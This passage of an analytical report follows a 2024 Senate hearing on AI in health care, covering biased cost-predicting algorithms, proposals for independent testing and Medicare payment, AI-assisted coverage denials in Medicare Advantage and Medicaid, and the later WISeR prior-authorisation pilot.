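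Obermeyer has an interest in this question because he co-founded Dandelion Health. Developers upload an algorithm, and the company runs it on a national set of patient data and reports how well it performs overall and in different groups. The service was free at the time, with funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the SCAN Foundation. He disclosed his role in footnotes to his prepared statement and written answers but did not mention it aloud at the hearing.

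A law requiring outside tests would make Dandelion's data more valuable, even if Dandelion never charged for testing. That is a good reason to have several competing testers and clear rules about who chooses them. Obermeyer's proposals included no such rules. This doesn't make the proposal for outside tests wrong, and Baicker, Mello and Sendak also wanted rigorous testing.

#### Data for outside testers

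Independent testers need patient data, which Obermeyer told Wyden was especially hard to get for Medicaid. Researchers can get Medicare data from one place, he said, but for Medicaid they have to combine records from individual states, which makes it very hard to audit the algorithms that affect Medicaid patients. He overstated this a little, since CMS compiles state records into national research files, although their quality varies by state.

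Obermeyer wanted health and child welfare agencies to open their data to researchers. When Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked about Rhode Island's database of insurance claims, he said the most useful thing the state could do was make access easier for researchers elsewhere. He thought secure cloud computing and sensible contracts could protect patients' privacy without burdensome rules. Mello also favoured wider access but noted that it is becoming easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining several sources. She considered the present risk fairly low.

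As Mello pointed out, better access to claims would not solve the problem of proxies, because claims data include only the care people use. Auditors would also need clinical records, such as the test results that the 2019 team had.

### Whether payment should wait for proof

Shen wanted Medicare to start paying for AI sooner. He argued that hospitals won't invest in AI if they cannot predict whether Medicare will cover it, and that if few hospitals use a product, CMS never gets the data to work out what it is worth. Menendez said Medicare was paying for fewer than 20 AI services, and that most had fewer than 1,000 claims nationwide in 2023.

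Shen proposed a separate payment for each FDA-cleared clinical AI service for five years, based on costs reported by the manufacturer. He said this would particularly help rural and underserved areas. It would also help Siemens Healthineers, which had more than 80 FDA-cleared products on the market.

He has a point about the lack of data. Someone has to use a new tool before anyone can find out how well it works in practice, and FDA clearance means that Medicare would not be paying for something completely untested. But a price based on manufacturers' costs would give them little reason to cut those costs. In the invented example, a company whose costs came to $500 a run could collect $500 for something worth $330, and Medicare might be overpaying for five years.

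Obermeyer's plan also doesn't wait for complete proof. It requires evidence that a tool predicts accurately, but starts paying before anyone has shown that patients live longer because of it. He and Shen differ over how much evidence should come before payment and whether the price should reflect a product's value or its cost. Either plan would benefit from Sendak's suggestion that hospitals regularly report how well a tool is working and that CMS cut the payment to any hospital where it has stopped being useful.

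Baicker preferred that CMS pay for better patient health and let doctors, hospitals and insurers decide whether AI helped. CMS would then not need to set a price for every algorithm, and a hospital that bought useless software would bear the loss. Sendak described a working example at Duke, which has an accountable care organisation, a group of providers that can share in the savings when it keeps Medicare patients healthy. The organisation pays for algorithms that identify patients at risk of complications and for specialists to review their cases. Duke had done this for more than eight years. Under ordinary fee-for-service payment, it would have earned revenue from treating those complications.

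Many benefits of prevention come too late for the insurer to profit from them. Baicker noted that an insurer may pay for care that prevents a heart attack 20 or 30 years later, when the patient is on Medicare. She proposed using AI to predict patients' future health and paying insurers more when they improve it. Her proposal could make prevention profitable, but it would also make the choice of label even more important. If the algorithm used future costs as a proxy for future health, an insurer could earn a bonus by making care harder to get.

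## How senators responded and what followed

After Obermeyer's opening statement, Wyden asked him roughly how many biased algorithms were in use in American health care. Obermeyer gave a figure for patients instead. He said that in 2019 companies, government programmes and academic research groups were all using cost-predicting algorithms to make decisions about health, which affected who got extra help among about 150 million people a year. A few minutes later, Wyden said that 100 million patients were victims of algorithmic bias.

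### From 150 million to 100 million

Obermeyer told Wyden about rebuilding the algorithm with its manufacturer, but said he didn't know whether the company was still selling the original. Treating this as a partial fix, Wyden lowered the figure and asked whether it was fair to say that 100 million patients were facing discrimination. According to the Senate Finance Committee's record, Obermeyer replied that he believed the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them, but he did not confirm the number. Wyden then told two colleagues who had just arrived that "it was his judgment that 100 million patients are still being victims".

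Nobody had calculated that figure, and it counts everyone an algorithm scores as someone it harms. Most of the 150 million are not Black, and the bias gives some white patients places in care management programmes that they would not otherwise get. Most Black patients are also healthy enough that no sensible label would put them in such a programme.

The 2019 study allows a rough estimate of how many more places would go to Black patients. If algorithms score 150 million people and every health system automatically selects the top 3 per cent, as the hospital in the study did, there would be 4.5 million places. When the researchers changed the label from total costs to chronic conditions, the Black share of the top group rose by 12.6 percentage points, which would be about 570,000 places a year. In their simulation that made patients at the cut-off equally healthy, it rose by 28.8 points,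 or about 1.3 million places.

Both estimates assume that one academic hospital resembles the whole country. They also leave out poorer and rural patients, who Obermeyer thought would lose out in the same way. And a score that is too low arguably wrongs a patient even if it doesn't affect whether she gets a place. Still, the estimates come to around half a million sick people missing out on help each year, which would be serious but is only about 1 per cent of Wyden's figure.

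Obermeyer's numbers also varied. In his spoken testimony, he said the algorithms affected decisions for "up to 150 million Americans", but his prepared statement said "hundreds of millions of patients" when discussing health systems around the world. The 2019 paper cited industry estimates of roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. All of these figures describe how many people the tools score. Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, had been more careful, saying that the Optum algorithm was "potentially impacting millions".

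### Whether the algorithms are still in use

Obermeyer wrote in his prepared statement that "many" of the biased algorithms remained in use, but said "some" when he testified. When Wyden pressed him, he explained that none of the companies had publicly disavowed such algorithms or made clear that they had stopped using them. This is weak evidence that the algorithms were still in use, since a company that had changed its label might say nothing to avoid drawing attention to the old one. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reported only that it was unclear whether the algorithm he studied was still on the market, which is probably the fairest reading of his testimony.

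Obermeyer also praised the letters that Wyden and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey sent to large health insurers after the study came out in 2019. He believed the letters had "a great impact", but he named no insurer that had changed anything because of them, and he immediately added that some of the algorithms were still in use.

The public evidence has hardly improved since the hearing. In June 2026, Obermeyer and the podcast host Chip Kahn discussed the industry's progress in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* One Boston health system is known to have switched its algorithm's label to chronic conditions in 2019, but nobody seems to have published how many others did. Counting them would be fairly easy if developers had to name their labels, as Obermeyer wanted.

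Less is known about other kinds of bias. Sendak told Wyden that he had spent six months working with a disability rights group and that there were almost no empirical studies of disability bias in the algorithms now used in health care.

### What the senators wanted

KFF Health News summed up the hearing by saying that Democrats wanted regulations and the industry wanted money. That summary is broadly right, although Democrats also asked about payment, and Republicans did not reject regulation outright.

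Wyden wanted to extend the protections in his Algorithmic Accountability Act to Medicare and Medicaid. He said the bill would require health care systems to check regularly whether the AI tools they built or bought worked as intended and whether the tools perpetuated harmful bias. Such checks could catch misuse that honest labelling alone might not stop. He thought the new rules proposed by federal agencies were a step forward but did not go far enough.

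Menendez and Cardin asked Obermeyer how to make AI fairer from the start. He told Cardin that an algorithm should predict what happens to a patient's health, because one that predicts doctors' decisions will copy their mistakes. An algorithm trained on who gets defibrillators today will recommend them for the same sort of people, whereas one trained on who suffers a fatal arrhythmia can find patients whom doctors miss. But he said that "every AI is a snowflake", so no single guideline would suit them all. Menendez also said that AI had helped researchers find cancer patients for five clinical trials, raising Black enrolment from about 4.8 to 10 per cent.

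Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, noted that Americans spend $4.5 trillion a year on health care, over 17 per cent of the economy, and asked how AI could reduce administrative costs. Obermeyer replied that some administrative decisions are also medical ones. For example, how soon a patient gets an appointment should depend on how sick she is. He thought AI could be especially powerful for such decisions. Choosing patients for care management is also both an administrative and a medical decision, so software that seems only to automate office work may need as much scrutiny as a diagnostic tool.

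Two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked mainly about payment. Young asked whether gaps in CMS's expertise were holding AI back. Blackburn had heard health care innovators in Nashville complain about reimbursement, and she asked whether the committee should "tighten this up". Both put their payment questions to Shen, who repeated his case for predictable payments. No senator who raised payment asked Obermeyer about tying an algorithm's price to its value.

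Crapo also said in his written statement that Medicare payment must keep pace with technology. He wanted Congress to understand how AI works in particular settings before legislating, and he warned that rigid laws could be out of date before they were enacted. But he wrote that improper denials or delays of needed care "warrant government scrutiny", and he wanted federal agencies to help rural and poorly funded providers learn to use AI.

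Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, agreed with the witnesses about transparency but did not trust the government to provide it. He said he had spent more than a year trying to get an analysis of reported vaccine side effects from federal health agencies. He thought the danger of AI was central control, and the solution was many systems monitoring one another, with researchers free to study anonymised data and doctors free to use their own judgement. Obermeyer also wanted outsiders to check algorithms, but he wanted the law to require it.

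Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, wanted clinicians to remain the "pilot", with AI as the co-pilot. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether patients should get the kind of information that Sendak's team had put on its labels for clinicians. Sendak called the lack of public documentation a "huge gap".

### The comparison with drugs

Cassidy asked who could regulate AI in health care. He suggested that AI might check other AI, that courts might work out the details as they had under antitrust law, or that a medical society such as the American College of Cardiology might vet the tools in its field. He leaned towards medical societies, though he acknowledged that a heart patient might also have kidney disease, diabetes and a risk of stroke. Mello doubted that the societies were capable of vetting the tools.

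Obermeyer suggested drug regulation as a model. The FDA requires a manufacturer to name the main health outcome a drug is supposed to affect and to show rigorously, usually in a randomised trial, that the drug affects it. He saw his demands for honest labelling and independent evaluation as the equivalent for algorithms.

Cassidy objected that every update would then need retesting. Obermeyer said continuous monitoring could deal with this, but Cassidy was running out of time and turned to Mello before Obermeyer could explain how.

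The objection is weaker for software than for drugs. A new drug trial can take years, but a tester that already holds suitable patient records can run an updated algorithm on them quickly. The tester would need to replace the records from time to time, because a developer that keeps seeing its results on the same data can adjust the algorithm to do well only on that data.

Monitoring an algorithm in use is slower. If it predicts patients' health over the next year, nobody can fully check today's predictions for a year.

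The comparison also breaks down because a drug trial tests whether patients do better, which Obermeyer's accuracy test would not.

### Denied claims in Medicare Advantage

Warren asked about insurers that use algorithms to decide what care they will cover. She cited a federal inspector general's finding that nearly one in five payment denials by Medicare Advantage insurers broke Medicare's coverage rules. More than 31 million people were enrolled in Medicare Advantage. She singled out UnitedHealthcare, which in 2020 bought NaviHealth, a company that sells AI for coverage decisions. According to an investigation she cited, UnitedHealthcare had pressed employees to follow NaviHealth's algorithm when deciding on nursing home care, even against doctors' orders.

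Obermeyer had not audited NaviHealth's algorithm, so he applied his general warning about AI that learns from past decisions. He said some well-insured people have stayed in nursing homes longer than they should have, and some vulnerable people have had to leave too early. He said AI takes that inequality and "encodes it as policy".

He also called this a missed opportunity. He said well-designed AI could use a patient's X-ray, the layout of her house and the public transport nearby to assess better than a doctor whether she needed to be in a nursing home.

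Developers would need a better label as well as better inputs. If the label is how long similar patients stayed in the past, knowing the layout of the house may only help the algorithm predict unfair decisions more accurately. A label such as whether the patient recovered safely after going home would be closer to what matters.

Senator Elizabeth Warren took up Obermeyer's warning but not the opportunity he described. She wanted CMS to bar insurers from using these algorithms in coverage decisions until it could verify that the algorithms followed Medicare's rules, according to her office's *At Hearing, Warren Calls Out Medicare Advantage Insurers for Using AI* (2024). She also attributed to Obermeyer a claim he had not made, that the algorithms would pad insurers' profits. Her demand for proof before use is close to his written proposal that Congress require independent evaluation before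 a tool affects patients, but testing whether denials are lawful differs from testing for accuracy and equity, as he proposed.

CMS already required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a medical professional review their decisions. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked whether human review was enough. Mello said there were few alternatives, but that CMS had not explained what a meaningful review was. She mentioned a lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna, which used an algorithm without AI, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. Mello wanted CMS to say how much freedom reviewers must have to overrule an algorithm, and to audit denials closely.

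The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on the same insurers that October. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care in advance, had risen every year as the company automated the process (Axios, *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans*, 2024). Automation may plausibly have contributed to the increase, but the timing does not prove that it did. CVS, another of the insurers, said that many of the documents in the report were outdated or drafts (Becker's Hospital Review, *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*). The subcommittee began its investigation in May 2023, so Obermeyer's testimony did not prompt it (Fierce Healthcare, *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*).

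### The Medicaid investigation

Wyden ended the hearing by discussing Medicaid. He described Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, whose hours of home care fell by 40 per cent after the state used an algorithm to recalculate her benefits. He then asked Mello and Obermeyer what his investigators should look for in Medicaid managed care, where states pay private insurers to provide coverage.

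That investigation also began before the hearing. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone and Wyden Launch Investigation into Medicaid Managed Care Plan Prior Authorization* (2023) announced it in September 2023. Wyden and Representative Frank Pallone had written to the seven largest Medicaid managed care insurers, which together refused about one in eight requests for prior authorisation. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Lawmakers want answers from UnitedHealth, other major payers on Medicaid prior auth*, they asked the insurers for details of any AI involved.

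Mello advised the investigators to find out which algorithms the insurers used, then ask the staff who reviewed decisions, in confidence if possible, what would happen to them if they overruled an algorithm. She advised against judging the algorithms by how often patients won on appeal, because few people on Medicaid appeal. Obermeyer said that if researchers could get the data more easily, AI could help work out who is eligible for Medicaid and detect abuses by the insurers.

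Wyden and Pallone do not appear to have published findings, and the practice they were investigating continues. States, insurers and health care providers are using AI and simpler rule-based algorithms to speed up prior authorisation in Medicaid, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme.

### Wyden's bill

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has not become law. Wyden introduced a new version in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced one in the House that September. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to make companies assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and health care. Lawmakers first introduced it in 2019, five years before the hearing, according to EPIC (2025), a digital rights group that supports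 the bill.

The Senate referred the new version to its Commerce Committee, so Wyden's own committee does not control it. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. The House version had 31 sponsors, all Democrats. Both versions will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### AI reviews in traditional Medicare

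CMS extended the use of AI in coverage decisions instead of keeping it out until it had been shown to work. In June 2025, the agency announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model for traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorisation. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, points out that the announcement came within days of CMS celebrating private insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorisation.

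Since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including some steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

CMS's aim of reducing unnecessary care is reasonable. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by providing care that patients don't need, and the agency cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Obermeyer also wanted AI to reduce useless care. Hanson describes WISeR's safeguards in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce the company's pay.

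The problem is that the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Medicare saves the same amount whether a company refuses a useless procedure or a necessary one of the same price, so savings are a poor proxy for waste. If a company wrongly refuses 20 patients and five win on appeal, it can still be paid for the other 15. Obermeyer's plan would have rewarded longer lives as well as lower costs.

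Most of the early problems were more basic. Letters that CMS released after a lawsuit show that in February, decision letters were pending for 459 patients' cases in New Jersey, some for as long as 23 days, though the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. In Washington, CMS questioned a pattern of denials. Two of the companies replied that they had largely fixed their problems, which they blamed mainly on a rushed start.

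In an April survey, hospitals in Washington said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The letters and the survey show delays, but they cannot establish whether AI misjudged patients or whether some groups fared worse than others. Answering those questions would require the kind of independent evaluation Obermeyer had proposed.

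Wyden led an attempt to repeal WISeR in May 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial* announced the resolution without mentioning Obermeyer or the 2024 hearing, and it objected to companies profiting from denials, not to racial bias. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up the resolution. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reported that the vote followed party lines. Opposition to WISeR is not limited to Democrats, however. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding.

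That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents will have another chance within days to stop the programme. If they fail, they could have a further chance after Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.
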